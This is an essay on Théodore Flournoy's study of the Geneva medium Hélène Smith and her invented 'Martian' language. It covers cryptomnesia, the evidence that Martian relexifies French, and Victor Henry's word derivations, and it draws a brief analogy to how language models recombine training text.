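# Cryptomnesia and the Invented Martian Language of Hélène Smith: Flournoy's Geneva Study and What It Suggests About Language Models

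## The medium, the psychologist and the séances

Hélène Smith is the pseudonym of Catherine-Élise Müller (1861–1929), an employee of a Geneva commercial house who held spiritualist séances in her free time. In trance she claimed to relive past lives as an Indian princess and as Queen Marie Antoinette, and to visit Mars, whose inhabitants spoke their own language. Théodore Flournoy (1854–1920), professor of psychology at the University of Geneva, sat with her for more than five years. In *From India to the Planet Mars*, Flournoy (1900) argued that Smith had unknowingly created the stories herself, partly from things she had read or heard and then forgotten, and that neither the dead nor Martians were involved. Psychologists call it cryptomnesia when a forgotten memory returns and the person takes it for something new or for a message from outside.

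### Smith and Flournoy

Smith had lived in Geneva since infancy. Her father, a Hungarian merchant, spoke five languages fluently, understood English fairly well and knew Latin and a little Greek. She hated studying languages and rebelled against German, which she took for three years. Flournoy suspected that she had inherited her father's gift in latent form. He looked up her marks at the intermediate school, where she spent one year and failed the final examinations. She then went to work, at fifteen according to Flournoy and at thirteen according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Catherine-Élise Muller (Hélène Smith)*, and rose to run a department. She worked nearly eleven hours a day, mostly on her feet. She gave her séances on Sundays and some weekday evenings and never accepted money for them, which removes the most obvious motive for fraud but leaves others. As a girl she had felt so foreign to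 her family that she once seriously asked her parents whether the nurse might have brought home the wrong child, and she told Flournoy that spiritism had surrounded her with sympathy and friendship. He traced the grandeur of her later trance roles to her early feeling that she belonged somewhere better.

Smith came to spiritism, the doctrine that the dead communicate with the living and are reborn, in the winter of 1891–92, when an acquaintance lent her a book on it. Flournoy dates her first sitting to 20 February 1892. Psi Encyclopedia gives September of that year, but Flournoy's date is probably right because it comes from notes kept by another member of the circle. By 1 April she was seeing faces and flowers in the dark, and a spirit calling himself Victor Hugo had announced that he was her protector.

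Flournoy had unusual training when he came to study Smith. According to Goldsmith's *The Life and Work of Theodore Flournoy, 1854-1920* (1979), he took a medical degree at Strasbourg, learned the new experimental psychology in Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory in Leipzig, and returned to Geneva, where he took up a chair in 1890 (Psi Encyclopedia's *Théodore Flournoy* gives 1891). The chair was in the faculty of science, which was new in Europe. In 1893 he tested a father and daughter who performed telepathy on stage, and found that the daughter failed whenever he kept the father completely silent. His maxims for such work were the "principle of Hamlet", that everything is possible, and the "principle of Laplace", that the weight of the evidence must match the strangeness of the claim.

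Auguste Lemaître, a teacher at the Collège de Genève, invited Flournoy to see Smith in December 1894. She described scenes that he recognized as events in his family from before his birth, and he went home hoping that he had at last found something beyond known science. His book about her ended their friendship. Smith rejected its conclusions, the two quarrelled over the royalties, and Flournoy gave half to her and half to the journal he had helped to found. An American admirer then offered her a salary that let her leave her job, and in later years she painted religious pictures.

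### How a sitting went

The sitters put their hands on a table in a darkened room and waited. Within a quarter of an hour, usually much sooner, Smith began to have visions. She described them aloud and repeated names she heard in her ear, while raps on the table spelled out short sentences that explained the visions.

Certain signs preceded a deeper state. Her mood changed, and she could not say why. She confused left and right, raising her left hand when someone asked for the right and insisting that she had made no mistake. She often stopped seeing one of the sitters, usually the person the coming scene concerned. On 3 March 1895 she could no longer see Flournoy's left middle finger, and when he hung his keys on it, she could not see them either. He had a part in the vision that followed.

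In full trance she acted out scenes, spoke in other voices and produced automatic writing, which her hand wrote without her conscious direction, often in a script unlike her own. Her spirit guide, Leopold, claimed to be the eighteenth-century adventurer Cagliostro and to have been hopelessly in love with Marie Antoinette. He communicated by raps, by movements of Smith's finger, in writing, or in a bass voice with an Italian accent. Smith never doubted that he was a separate being, but Flournoy thought he was a part of her. She woke in stages, falling asleep again several times. When she finally woke, she always asked what time it was and remembered nothing of the trance.

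This amnesia was new. Until early 1895 Smith had stayed half awake at her sittings and had enjoyed the visions as a spectacle. Custom forbade anyone to touch a medium, and Flournoy followed it for three sittings. At the fourth he began testing feeling and movement in her hands, and he repeated the tests on 3 February 1895. He found disturbances like those that doctors of the time described in hysteria or produced by hypnotic suggestion. Four days later, at a sitting that Flournoy did not attend, she fell completely asleep for the first time. From then on she was fully entranced for at least a few moments at nearly every sitting, and she had to learn from the sitters what she had said and done. Flournoy feared that he had largely caused the change. His only evidence was the timing, and he allowed that her constitution might have brought on the trances anyway and that his tests had only hastened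 them.

He also tried to measure how deep the state was. Before one sitting of nearly three hours, her right-hand grip averaged 26.5 kilograms. It averaged 5.7 kilograms a few minutes after she woke and 21 an hour later. Before the sitting, a gauge pressed against her finger hurt at about 20 to 30 grams; afterwards, it caused no pain even at its limit of 100 grams. But grip depends on effort, and a person who expects to wake up weak may well squeeze weakly.

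### Three romances

Many of Smith's messages were isolated items like those other mediums gave, such as medical advice or news from a dead relative. Three stories that continued from one sitting to another for years set her apart. Flournoy called them romances and compared them to the serial daydreams in which people imagine themselves as heroes. He attributed them to the subliminal imagination, meaning invention that happens outside waking awareness. The idea of a "subliminal" self came from the English psychical researcher F. W. H. Myers.

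In the Indian romance, which Flournoy called "Hindoo", Smith was Simandini, daughter of an Arab sheik and eleventh wife of Prince Sivrouka Nayaka, who built the fortress of Tchandraguiri in 1401. Some of these details also appear in an old French history of India by de Marlès. Simandini spoke something that resembled Sanskrit. On 10 March 1895 Smith mimed Simandini's death on the prince's funeral pyre. The scene lasted eight minutes, and Smith's breathing stopped for some seconds while Flournoy felt her pulse. Leopold had identified Flournoy as the prince reborn, and Flournoy asked his readers to pardon the immodesty of the role.

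The Martian romance began on 25 November 1894 at Lemaître's house, shortly before Flournoy's first visit and some months after Lemaître had said he wished to know what happened on other planets. Smith felt herself float through coloured fog, landed, and saw carriages that ran without horses or wheels. The subject then lapsed for nearly fifteen months. It returned in February 1896 and grew to include landscapes, a banquet, and a sorcerer named Astané, whose pet, which had a head like a cabbage, fetched his telescope. Smith also began to show glossolalia, which is speech in what seems to be an unknown language, produced without deliberate composition. Her Martian used strange words with French grammar.

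The Royal romance, already outlined at sittings in December 1893, cast Smith as the reincarnation of Marie Antoinette, reborn in humble circumstances as a punishment for her sins. As the queen, she held lively conversations with the sitters, answering too quickly and aptly to have prepared her replies. The role also emerged outside the séances. Once, when someone asked her about some blue ribbon, she surprised herself by answering in four lines of rhyme. When she wrote them down, her handwriting changed in places and she gave one verb an eighteenth-century spelling. However, Psi Encyclopedia reports almost no likeness between her signature as the queen and Marie Antoinette's own.

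### What the records contain

Flournoy attended most of the sittings from the winter of 1894–95 on. For those he missed, he relied on notes by Lemaître and by a Professor Cuendet, vice-president of the city's spiritist society. He also had Smith's letters and many conversations with her and her mother, and at his request she wrote down in pencil the visions that came to her at home, mostly in the early morning. The records of the 1892 and 1893 sittings are weaker. The hostess of Smith's circle at the time kept brief and obscure minutes, and Smith herself was secretary for thirty sittings, taking down headings during the sitting and writing out the rest the next day.

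Flournoy found hardly any evidence about Smith's life before 1892 beyond the school register and a pastor who spoke warmly of her character. The accounts of her childhood visions, including the odd characters she remembered slipping into letters to her friends in place of French ones, rest mostly on what she and her mother recalled long afterwards, when years of spiritist talk could have influenced their memories. Leopold supplied some details when Flournoy questioned him about Smith's girlhood. Flournoy treated his answers as confirmation of her dates, which is odd, because if Leopold was a part of Smith, both accounts came from the same person. Flournoy could learn almost nothing about what she had read, or heard read, as a girl.

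### Cryptomnesia and recombination

That last gap weakens any claim of cryptomnesia. In *Cryptomnesia and Parapsychology* (2017, first published in 1983), Stevenson points out that a sceptic who asserts cryptomnesia also bears a burden of proof. The sceptic must find a source that agrees in detail with what the subject produced, and show that the subject definitely or probably encountered it.

The evidence for what popular accounts call the first documented case of cryptomnesia, from 1874, was not published until 1897. At a sitting in 1874, the English medium Stainton Moses passed on messages said to come from dead brothers named Jones. The researcher Frank Podmore later matched them to an obituary notice printed in *The Times* six days before the sitting, which contained every detail in the messages. Popular accounts say Moses had unknowingly taken the details from the newspaper, but nobody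 has shown that he saw the notice. Stevenson rates the case as possible, perhaps probable, and unproven.

In a second Moses case, an argument that he had copied from newspapers turned out to rest on a widow's mistake. The spirit of one Abraham Florentine gave an age at death that matched two American newspapers but not his widow's account. Because the widow was assumed to be right, the shared error seemed to prove that Moses had copied from the press. Many years later, Stevenson obtained the death certificate and found that the widow had been wrong, so there was no shared error.

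The same popular accounts say that Flournoy, "a psychiatrist", coined the word "cryptomnesia" for Smith. He had a medical degree but never practised. Myers credited him with introducing the term, without saying where, and Stevenson could not trace its first use, but Flournoy certainly used it in his book of 1900. *Cryptomnesia and Plagiarism* says the term at first covered hidden memories recoverable only in altered states of consciousness, and now covers memories that surface in ordinary consciousness without being recognized as memories. Even among the people around Smith, Flournoy used it to mean memories from her present life, while the spiritists meant memories from an earlier one. Smith knew Flournoy's version, and it irritated her.

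Flournoy gives a very plain example of cryptomnesia from Smith's workplace. A clerk asked her where a missing pattern was. She replied without thinking that it had gone to a certain customer, then saw the number 18 before her in large black figures and added that this was eighteen days ago. The clerk smiled, because customers had to return patterns within three days, but the firm's records proved Smith right. She had recalled the fact correctly without remembering that she had ever learned it.

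Flournoy thought the Martian romance drew on the past, perhaps on pictures and descriptions of tropical countries that Smith had met with as a child, but he denied that it was a simple return of old memories. He called it "a very active process" whose materials had been "recombined and moulded in a very original fashion". He had some evidence that this process continued between sittings. Smith sometimes performed a scene that made no sense in the company present but would have suited the circle she had been due to meet eight days before, as though she had prepared it and then had to get rid of it. In his concluding chapter, which Alvarado quotes at length, Flournoy likewise attributes the growth of the stories to emotional shocks and suggestion from the sitters, and the elements of truth in them to cryptomnesia.

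Recombination (making something new out of remembered material) requires different proof from the return of a memory. A claim that a memory has returned can fail if no source turns up or if the subject could not have seen the source. Recombination is much harder to refute, because almost any story can be broken down into pieces its author might have come across somewhere. Flournoy therefore needed to show which pieces Smith had used and what she had done to them.

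Much the same question now comes up about language models. A language model is a computer program that calculates what is likely to follow a stretch of text, and it writes by adding one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Its developers adjust it repeatedly until it is good at predicting the text in an enormous collection of writing, called its training data. In conversation it can produce a persona, a character with a stable manner and way of describing itself. If a passage or persona looks new, the program may have reproduced something from its training data nearly intact, or it may have made something out of many pieces, and nothing in the text marks which. Whether Smith's case helps with this question depends first on how good Flournoy's evidence was, and his evidence was strongest for the Martian language.

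## How Flournoy showed that Martian follows French

Flournoy claimed no skill as a linguist and printed all the Martian he had collected so that better-qualified readers could correct him. He argued that Martian was a language rather than noise, and that it was French with other words in place of the French ones. The modern term for this is relexification, which means replacing a language's words while keeping its grammar and word order.

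### Forty texts

Flournoy called Martian a language because Smith pronounced distinct words, the words expressed definite ideas, and they kept their meanings, apart from some slips, through about three years of records. Martian also had its own sound, so the sitters could tell from the first syllables whether she was speaking it or the Sanskrit-like speech of the Indian romance.

Much of her Martian speech does not meet this standard. When it first appeared, on 2 February 1896, she spoke most of it quickly, and Flournoy took it for gibberish, like that of children pretending to speak Chinese. At a sitting in May 1897 she made a long speech too fast for anyone to write down a word. The sitters could record only what she said slowly or wrote, so the evidence for stable meanings comes from a selection of what she produced.

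The selection consists of forty numbered texts, dated from February 1896 to June 1899, and a few stray words. Smith heard most of the texts spoken in her visions and repeated them aloud or noted them in pencil. She spoke others in trance. Twelve are in Martian writing. She copied some of these from letters she saw in front of her and wrote the others automatically, either in trance or, at home, without understanding what she wrote. The twelve contain about 300 words, 160 of them different, and use 21 letters.

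Smith began translating Martian on 2 November 1896. The translations supposedly came from Esenale, a sitter's dead son who knew both languages because he had since lived and died on Mars. Flournoy laid his hand on Smith's forehead and spoke Esenale's name, and she answered in a soft, melancholy voice, giving the Martian and then the French. Rosenberg (2000), in *Speaking Martian*, retells the first such scene, in which Smith translated twelve Martian words into twelve French ones meaning "This is the house of the great man Astané, whom you have seen."

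### One sentence, word by word

Text 37 shows the method most clearly. On the morning of 24 March 1899, Smith saw Astané, the Martian sorcerer. He seized her hand, and she wrote a sentence that she said she could not understand. Esenale translated it on 4 June.

| Martian | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Astané | Astané | Astané |
| bounié | cherche | seeks |
| zé | le | the |
| buzi | moyen | means |
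| ti | de | of |
| di | te | you |
| triné | parler | to speak |
| nâmi | beaucoup | much |
| ni | et | and |
| ti | de | of |
| di | te | you |
| umêzé | faire | to make |
| séïmiré | comprendre | to understand |
| bi | son | his |
| tarvini | langage | language |

In English, the sentence means that Astané is looking for a way to speak to you at length and to make you understand his language. The Martian and French versions each have fifteen words, in the same order. English puts "you" after "speak", where French puts *te* before *parler*, and it splits "make you understand", where French keeps *faire comprendre* together. French also needs *de* before each infinitive phrase, and the Martian has *ti* in both places. Flournoy wrote that he knew of no language that always gave exactly one word for each word of French.

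### Sounds and letters

Every Martian sound, vowel or consonant, exists in French. The languages of neighbouring countries have sounds that French lacks, such as the German *ch* or the English *th*, but Martian apparently had none. The only differences Flournoy noticed were two French sounds he never found in Martian, the *j* of *juger* and the sound of *x*. The note-takers were French speakers who spelled what they heard in French letters, which could have hidden small differences. A strongly foreign consonant would have been harder to miss, especially for Flournoy, who had studied in Germany.

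Martian used these sounds in very different proportions from French. Flournoy counted the vowels in the Martian texts and their French translations. He grouped them by pitch, since each vowel has a characteristic resonance, high for *i* and low for *ou*.

| Vowels | Martian | French |
|---|---|---|
| High (*i* and sounded *e*) | 73.3% | 32.3% |
| Middle (*a* and *o*) | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Low (*u*, mute *e*, nasals and vowels such as *ou*) | 8.0% | 48.4% |

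Flournoy connected the high vowels of Martian with the bright colours of the Martian visions. Research on coloured hearing, in which sounds call up colours, had found that people tend to match high sounds with vivid colours and low sounds with dark ones. He concluded that one emotional state had produced both the visions and the language. His vowel count is useful, but this explanation of it is a guess. His more detailed figures suggest a simpler one, that Smith may have dropped the vowels that would make her sound like a French speaker. The nasal vowels (as in *un*, *on* and *an*), together with *ou*, *oi* and *eu*, make up 24.5% of the French vowels but only 2.1% of the Martian ones, and mute *e* falls from 20.8% to 3.6%.

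Martian is written from left to right, and each letter stands for a French letter, although the script looks rather like an Oriental inscription. Martian lacks five of the twenty-six letters in the French alphabet. It has no *j* or *x*, whose sounds are missing from the language, and no *q*, *w* or *y*, which would only duplicate *k*, *v* and *i*. Flournoy thought the inventor had worked through the French alphabet in order, because neighbouring French letters, such as *g* and *h* or *k*, *l*, *m* and *n*, have similar shapes in Martian.

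The sitters had worked out the first letters by guessing. On 22 August 1897, Smith saw three Martians holding white wands with writing on them, which she copied. The sitters supposed that the first three words were the Martians' names and matched the letters accordingly, so the correspondence they found might partly reflect their own guesses. But the next morning Smith discovered that she had written labels with French words in Martian letters, among them *lumière* ("light") and *prairie* ("meadow"). She had used the alphabet to spell French directly, without a translation by Esenale.

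Some spelling habits came from French too. Martian *c* is used in the same three ways as in French, and *s* is hard except between vowels, where it sounds like *z*, although Martian already had a letter *z* for that sound. Martian also marked the plural with a small wavy sign that Smith never pronounced. The French plural *s* is also normally silent, because speakers stopped pronouncing it centuries ago while writers kept it. Martian has no other silent letters of this kind. Smith pronounced even final consonants, which are often silent in French.

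### Homonyms

Flournoy concluded from homonyms (words that sound alike but differ in meaning) that the inventor had worked from the sound of French words, not their sense. The French preposition *à* ("to") and the verb form *a* ("has") sound the same, and Martian has one word, *é*, for both. Someone who started from the ideas would have had no reason to give them the same word. Text 27, about a boat struggling against the current, uses *é* three times in *hed é ti zi mazêté é poviné é nini*, for *il a de la peine à arriver à nous* ("it is having trouble reaching us"). The first *é* is "has" and the other two are "to".

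Flournoy found that the Martian word *zé* translates French *le* both as the article "the" and as the pronoun "him" or "it". He also noticed that Martian *ni* ("and") and *né* ("is") resemble each other much as French *et* and *est* do. Adding *é* to *ni* gives *nié* ("been"), just as adding *é* to *et* gives *été*.

The Martian texts also use one word, *zi*, for two French words that sound the same, the feminine article *la* (text 31) and the adverb *là*, "there" (text 40). In text 26, however, the word for *là* is *zé*, normally the masculine "the". When Flournoy asked Smith whether she had copied it wrongly, she checked it against the letters she saw in the air and said it was correct. He had already suspected a confusion of *là* with *la* in a text from November 1896.

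Shared accidents like these are better evidence than shared rules, because languages can share rules without any contact. Many unrelated languages put the subject before the verb or form a plural by adding something to the noun. But "has" and "to" sound alike in French because two unrelated Latin words, *habet* and *ad*, wore down to the same vowel. Any homonyms in a language with a different history should fall on other words. Among 160 words there are 12,720 possible pairs, so a single pair of homonyms placed at random would very rarely be this one. The true odds are less extreme, because short, common words coincide more easily than long ones and French has several pairs of homonyms that could have matched.

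Some of the examples are also weaker evidence than others. *Ni* and *né* are only similar, as very short words often are. The two uses of *le* have a common origin, and Italian has a comparable overlap. The words for "has" and "to" also sound alike in Italian and Spanish, which inherited them from the same Latin words. The homonyms therefore show that Martian was modelled on a language descended from Latin, but they do not by themselves show that the language was French.

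The one apparent exception is in text 8. French *si* can mean "so" or "if", and Martian has *ii* for the first and *izi* for the second. But *mais* ("but") also appears there in two forms, *izâ* and *iâ*, with the same meaning, so the difference between *ii* and *izi* may be a slip.

### Grammar and word order

The syntax does point specifically to French. French normally negates a verb by putting *ne* before it and *pas* after it. In text 17, "do not fear" is *kié nipuné ani*, for *ne crains pas*, with *kié* in the place of *ne* and *ani* in the place of *pas*. The same text has *cé kié mache di pédriné*, for *je ne puis te quitter*, "I cannot leave you". Here *ani* is missing, just as formal French drops *pas* after *puis*.

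Flournoy's best-known example is an unneeded *m* in text 15. When *il* follows a verb ending in a vowel in a French question, a *t* separates the vowels, as in *reviendra-t-il*, "will he come back?" The Martian version is *bérimir m hed*, with an *m* where French has its *t*. *Bérimir* ends in a consonant, so the *m* serves no purpose except to match the French. In text 30, *bindié idé* stands for *trouve-t-on*, "does one find", with no consonant between the vowels, although one would have been of some use there. Flournoy had pointed out the useless *m* to Smith a week earlier and thought that his criticism might have caused the change.

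Text 20 follows French in several ways. A young Martian woman, Matêmi, tells her friend Siké about a little black bird that came to her window and says *êzi érié é nié pavinée*, for *mon âme a été joyeuse*, "my soul was joyful". *Âme* is feminine, but French uses *mon* instead of *ma* before a feminine noun that begins with a vowel. The Martian also uses the masculine *êzi* here, although it uses the feminine *êzé* a few words earlier for *ma fenêtre*, "my window". Yet *pavinée* ends like a feminine adjective, as *joyeuse* does in French. The same sentence also follows French in using different auxiliaries for the past of two verbs, with *né amé*, literally "is come", for "came" and *é nié*, "has been", for "was".

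The Martian phrase *zé niké crizi capri* translates as *le petit oiseau noir*, "the little black bird", with "little" before the noun and "black" after it. French likewise puts a few common adjectives before the noun and most others after it. French also merges *de* and *le* into *du*, "of the". Martian has *ti* for *de* and *zé* for *le*, but for *du* it uses a separate word, *té*, rather than a combination of the two.

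For example, Martian *ké* shares the many uses of French *que*. In the texts it stands for "whom" in "whom you have seen", "that" in "remember that Matêmi will await", "how" in "how happy I am" and "let" in "let your hand withdraw". English uses four different words here, and a language unrelated to French would group these uses under one word only by coincidence.

Flournoy slightly overstated the case when he described the inventor's method as taking French phrases and replacing each word with another "chosen at random". Verbs that Esenale translated with a French future nearly always end in *-ir*. For example, *trinir* is *parlera* ("will speak"), from *triné*, *parler*, and *véchir* is *verras* ("will see"). The first-person *pourrai*, "I shall be able", is *machiri*, and the second-person *pourras* is *machir*. The inventor therefore had some feeling for stems and endings, but followed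 those of French. Elsewhere Martian has fewer forms than French. *Séïmiré* means both "to understand" and "I understand", for which French has separate forms, *comprendre* and *comprends*.

The inventor had been most original in the vocabulary, and Flournoy could find no rule for deriving Martian words from French ones. He did notice that many Martian words were the same length as their French equivalents, such as *haudan* for *maison* ("house") and *valini* for *visage* ("face").

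### Did the translations create the match?

All the evidence so far depends on the French translations, which came from Smith herself. Flournoy considered whether a believer in Martian could argue that Esenale had rearranged natural Martian into French order, as a schoolbook rearranges a Latin sentence to fit its translation. He answered that the sitters already had the Martian on paper, often weeks or months before Esenale translated it. The dates he printed confirm this order of events for about half of the forty texts, including some with gaps of only a few days. The longest gap was more than five months, for text 24, which Smith noted on 11 March 1898 and Esenale translated on 21 August. For these texts, at least, Esenale cannot have rearranged the words at the time of translation.

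The delay does not rule out the possibility that Smith wrote a string of meaningless words in March and attached a French sentence to it in June, one word to each. The recurrence of words is a better test of this than the dates. Thirteen of the fifteen words in text 37 had already appeared in earlier texts, translated with the same meaning or, as with "seek" and "seeks", with another form of the same French verb. *Bounié*, *séïmiré* and *triné* occur together in text 21, which Esenale had translated more than a year before, and *umêzé*, "make" or "do", occurs in text 35. *Bi*, "his", was new, but its feminine and plural forms were known. With a list of the earlier translations, a sitter could have read the sentence before Esenale said anything, except for *buzi*, "means".

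The exact match in the number of words is less secure, because the sitters worked to obtain it. In *The Making of Martian*, Cifali consulted the original notes of Auguste Lemaître, the teacher who had brought Flournoy to the sittings. On 8 November 1896 Lemaître wrote down a Martian sentence as well as he could, asked for a word-by-word translation, and admitted that he had not divided the words properly. Three weeks later he had Smith repeat certain words to learn where to separate them. Cifali also cites a note by Flournoy saying that Esenale often translated several words together, and that in doubtful cases the sitters made him repeat them one at a time until they corresponded exactly.

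In her pencilled notes, Smith once wrote *misse messe as si lé* for what became *mis mess assilé*, "a great, immense", so five words became three. For the texts she only heard, the French helped to decide where one Martian word ended and the next began, so a perfect match in word count is weaker evidence than Flournoy thought. Written texts such as number 37 are better evidence because the Martian sentence was on paper first.

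Cifali goes further and asks whether the questioners themselves created Martian. They wanted a translation, then exact words, then writing, and Smith gave them each in turn. Their requests may well explain why Martian had a dictionary and did not remain a stream of musical sounds. They do not explain the *m* in *bérimir m hed* or the masculine "my" before "soul". Asking Smith to repeat a word more slowly would not produce those features unless her Martian already followed French.

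The grammar shows what the inventor worked from, but none of this evidence can decide whether Smith made the language unconsciously. Flournoy thought that no sensible adult would pass off such a transparent disguise as the language of Mars, and he concluded that a childlike part of her had done it in good faith. But an adult who disliked languages and knew little about them might produce the same thing on purpose. Until October 1898, Flournoy avoided showing Smith the alphabet or the full translations. Cifali, however, believes that she read the séance records, which would have given her some opportunity to learn her own vocabulary while awake.

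### Flournoy or Saussure?

Some accounts give part of the credit to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, then the University of Geneva's specialist in Oriental languages. According to Psi Encyclopedia, he helped Flournoy uncover the structure of Martian and held that it was a distinct language strongly derived from French. It cites a 1986 book by Olivier Flournoy that contains letters between the two men. Saussure may have expressed this view privately, but in the chapter on Martian, Flournoy presents the arguments as his own and asks better linguists for help.

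*La glossolalie d'Hélène Smith* (Brunet, 2008) also reports that Flournoy consulted Saussure and other specialists about the Sanskrit-like speech but analysed the Martian himself. Victor Henry, a French linguist who published a book on Martian in 1901, skipped the grammar and syntax because he thought Flournoy had already examined them thoroughly. The published demonstration is therefore Flournoy's, though Saussure may have commented on it to him.

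### Did the inventor know German?

Flournoy also concluded that the part of Smith that made Martian was a survival from her childhood, before she began German lessons. This conclusion has held up less well. Smith had studied German for three years. German has three genders, sounds that French lacks and a different word order, and Flournoy found it hard to believe that someone who knew even a little German could invent a language that showed none of these features. He inferred that the inventor knew only French.

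In Flournoy's own list of words, *modé*, "mother", and *gudé*, "good", reminded him of German or English, but he set such likenesses aside as the sort of thing a learned humorist could multiply for ever. Henry took them more seriously and, Brunet reports, counted German, which Smith had studied between the ages of twelve and fifteen, among the sources of the Martian vocabulary. According to Rosenberg, Flournoy accepted Henry's finding that several languages had contributed, and used it to support his idea that Martian was the invention of Smith's younger self, aged about ten or twelve. Psi Encyclopedia says Engels argued in 2008 that Smith's basic knowledge of German had also influenced the construction of Martian. The encyclopedia gives no examples, so it is unclear whether this means the words alone or the grammar as well.

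Only German grammar would be a problem for the claim that Martian follows French, and the sentences Flournoy printed show little sign of it. In "whom you have seen", German would put "have" at the end, *den du gesehen hast*, but the Martian *ké dé mé véche* follows the French order, *que tu as vu*. Even the German-looking *gudé* appears in *zée métiché oné gudé*, which matches the French *les hommes sont bons* ("the men are good") word for word.

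German words in Martian would still refute the argument about age, since a child who had not yet started German could not have borrowed from it, but their absence would barely support it. Smith hated her German lessons and may have retained very little from them, or she may not have drawn on German when she made up words. People do not use everything they know each time they invent something, so a missing language is poor evidence of how old the inventor was.

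## Victor Henry's search for the origin of the Martian words

In *Le langage martien* (1901), Victor Henry, professor of Sanskrit and comparative grammar at the University of Paris, claimed to have found the origin of nearly all of the roughly 300 Martian words in Flournoy's forty texts. He said most came from French, and many of the others from German or from Hungarian, the native language of Smith's father. Flournoy, by contrast, supposed that Smith had chosen the words at random.

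If Henry was right, Smith invented almost nothing, and even the strangest part of the Martian romance recombined words she had once heard or read.

### Why Henry took up Martian

In an 1896 book, Henry had already argued that speakers know nothing about how they form language. His colleague Michel Bréal had since published a study of how words change their meanings, and Henry thought it assumed conscious intention on almost every page. Smith seemed to offer a way to test Henry's theory. If a woman in trance altered meanings in the same ways as whole nations do over centuries, those changes could not require intention. Linguists could usually study only finished languages, but Henry thought he could now watch one form.

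Henry had once hoped that hypnosis might uncover a natural link between sound and meaning in the first human speech. Smith disappointed him because she was too well educated and her memory was too full of books and lessons.

Henry believed that nobody can make up a word from nothing. Suppose, he wrote, that a man decided for no reason to call a table *mèche* and an inkwell *sûr*. He would have great trouble remembering these words, and even while inventing them he would have to fight off the associations that a table or an inkwell brings to mind. But Smith often repeated her words correctly weeks later, when Esenale translated them. Henry concluded that some association linked each word to its meaning, and he set out to find these associations.

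This argument is weak. Anyone who learns a foreign language memorizes thousands of words with no obvious connection to their meanings. Smith may also have had help, if Cifali is right that she read the séance records.

### Languages and permitted changes

Henry looked for each word's origin in French first and turned to other languages only when he found no source there. He tried German next because Smith had taken lessons in it. Hungarian was harder to justify. Brunet reports that Smith maintained her father had never spoken it to her, but Henry refused to believe that a father would never let slip an endearment or the name of a bird. Henry came from Alsace and sometimes used phrases from the Colmar dialect with his daughters, yet he thought that, if asked, they would say in good faith that they knew no words of it. The comparison is reasonable, but it shows only that Smith could have heard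 some Hungarian. Henry also attributed a few words to English and Sanskrit, and occasionally one to Italian or French slang.

Henry allowed many changes of sound. Vowels could change almost freely. *T* could become *d*, *r* could become *l*, *s* could become *sh*, and *f* could become *b*. He based the last change on a guess about why Smith avoided *f*. A letter could also become its neighbour in the alphabet. Sounds could change places, and the beginning, middle or end of a word could disappear. Smith could also add a meaningless Martian ending such as *-iné* or *-é*.

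Henry had evidence for some of these operations. In November 1896 the Martian for "little" was *kiné*. A year later it was *niké*, with the consonants reversed, and Smith had not used the word in any recorded text in between. The reversal may have been a slip of memory rather than a method of making words, but it shows that sounds could change places in her Martian.

The changes of meaning were just as free. A word could come to mean a quality of the thing it named, something often mentioned with it, or even its opposite. Words could also blend. Henry had heard a nervous girl on horseback ask for the *rides*, a blend of *rênes*, *guides* and *bride* (reins and bridle), and people handed them to her without noticing the mistake. He also allowed puns, including puns between languages. As a small child he had heard that sailors threw out the *ancre* ("anchor"), and for years he pictured them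 pouring *encre* ("ink") into the sea. The two words sound the same, so nobody could have detected his mistake in French. If he had known German, he might have said that they were throwing *Tinte* ("ink"), and nobody would have understood why.

Each of these things happens in real languages, but linguists do not accept that two words are related merely because some possible series of changes connects them. They look for changes that recur. Latin *pater*, *piscis* and *pes* correspond to English *father*, *fish* and *foot*, with *f* for *p* each time, and a proposed relative that breaks the pattern needs a special explanation. Henry stated that no such sound laws could apply to Martian, because a single person had altered the words as she pleased. He was probably right, but without sound laws he lacked the usual safeguard against mistaking coincidence for a real connection.

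### Eight derivations

The table runs from the most convincing of these derivations to the most strained. The last column gives Henry's own opinion of each.

| Martian | Meaning | Henry's steps | Henry's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *chiré* | son | French *chéri*, "darling"; the vowels change places | Obvious |
| *imâ* | sky | German *Himmel*; the *h* and the end of the word disappear | Unmistakable |
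| *lâmi* | here is | Hungarian *lám*, "look!"; add *-i* | Self-evident |
| *bindié* | finds | German *finden*; *f* becomes *b*, and a Martian ending replaces *-en* | Almost certain |
| *tarvini* | language | Hungarian *törvény*, "law"; from law to appearing in court, to a lawyer's speech, to language | Striking match of consonants |
| *tiziné* | tomorrow | French *demain* sounds like *deux mains*, "two hands"; two hands have ten fingers; "ten" in Hungarian is *tíz*; add *-iné* | A very simple pun |
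| *éréduté* | solitary | Split French *solitaire* into *sol*, *i* and *taire*; *taire* sounds like *terre*, "earth", in German *Erde*, which gives *éréd*; *sol* is a musical note, so put another note, *ut*, in its place; change *i* to *é* | Mathematical |
| *amiché* | hands | French *main* is *Hand* in German; *Hand* recalls the end of *Ameshaspand*, a guardian spirit in Persian religion; keep the first two syllables of that name | Hardly doubtful |

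Henry has a good case for deriving *chiré* from *chéri*. Smith certainly knew the French word, the change is small, and *chiré* occurs five times, always in affectionate passages. The earliest recorded Martian words also support Henry. On 2 February 1896 Smith used *métiche*, *médache* and *métaganiche* for *monsieur*, *madame* and *mademoiselle*. Each keeps the first letter of the French title, and Henry compared the endings to those that French slang uses to disguise words. *Métiche* later became the ordinary Martian word for "man".

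A German origin for *imâ* is also plausible, since any schoolgirl would have learned *Himmel*. *Cen*, "beautiful", probably comes from *schön*, and its feminine, *céné*, resembles the German *schöne*.

*Tarvini*, "language", is harder to judge. It has the consonants of the Hungarian *törvény*, "law", in the same order, and Smith used it, or the variant *tarviné*, four times. But she had no obvious reason to call language "law". Henry also traced *uzir*, "will say", to a Hungarian word for a lawyer. He remarked on Smith's curious liking for legal terms and wondered whether her father had once had a lawsuit in Hungary. Yet he had introduced the Hungarian words as the kind a child picks up at home, such as exclamations, endearments and the names of familiar objects. Legal terms do not fit that description, and neither does *üzem*, a word for a business operation, from which he derived *umézé*,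 "to do".

With *éréduté* and *amiché*, Henry had to imagine every step. Nobody had found the Oriental novel in which he supposed Smith had seen the name *Ameshaspand*. He admitted that the derivation looked so improbable that he would not have dared to print it if probability were a fair standard for a dream. But without that standard, it is hard to see how one could distinguish a good derivation from a bad one. Henry did not become less confident as the steps multiplied. He was as sure of *éréduté* as of *chiré*, yet he left *lâmée* ("until") unexplained because he thought the French *là même* ("right there") was too easy.

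### How much could chance produce?

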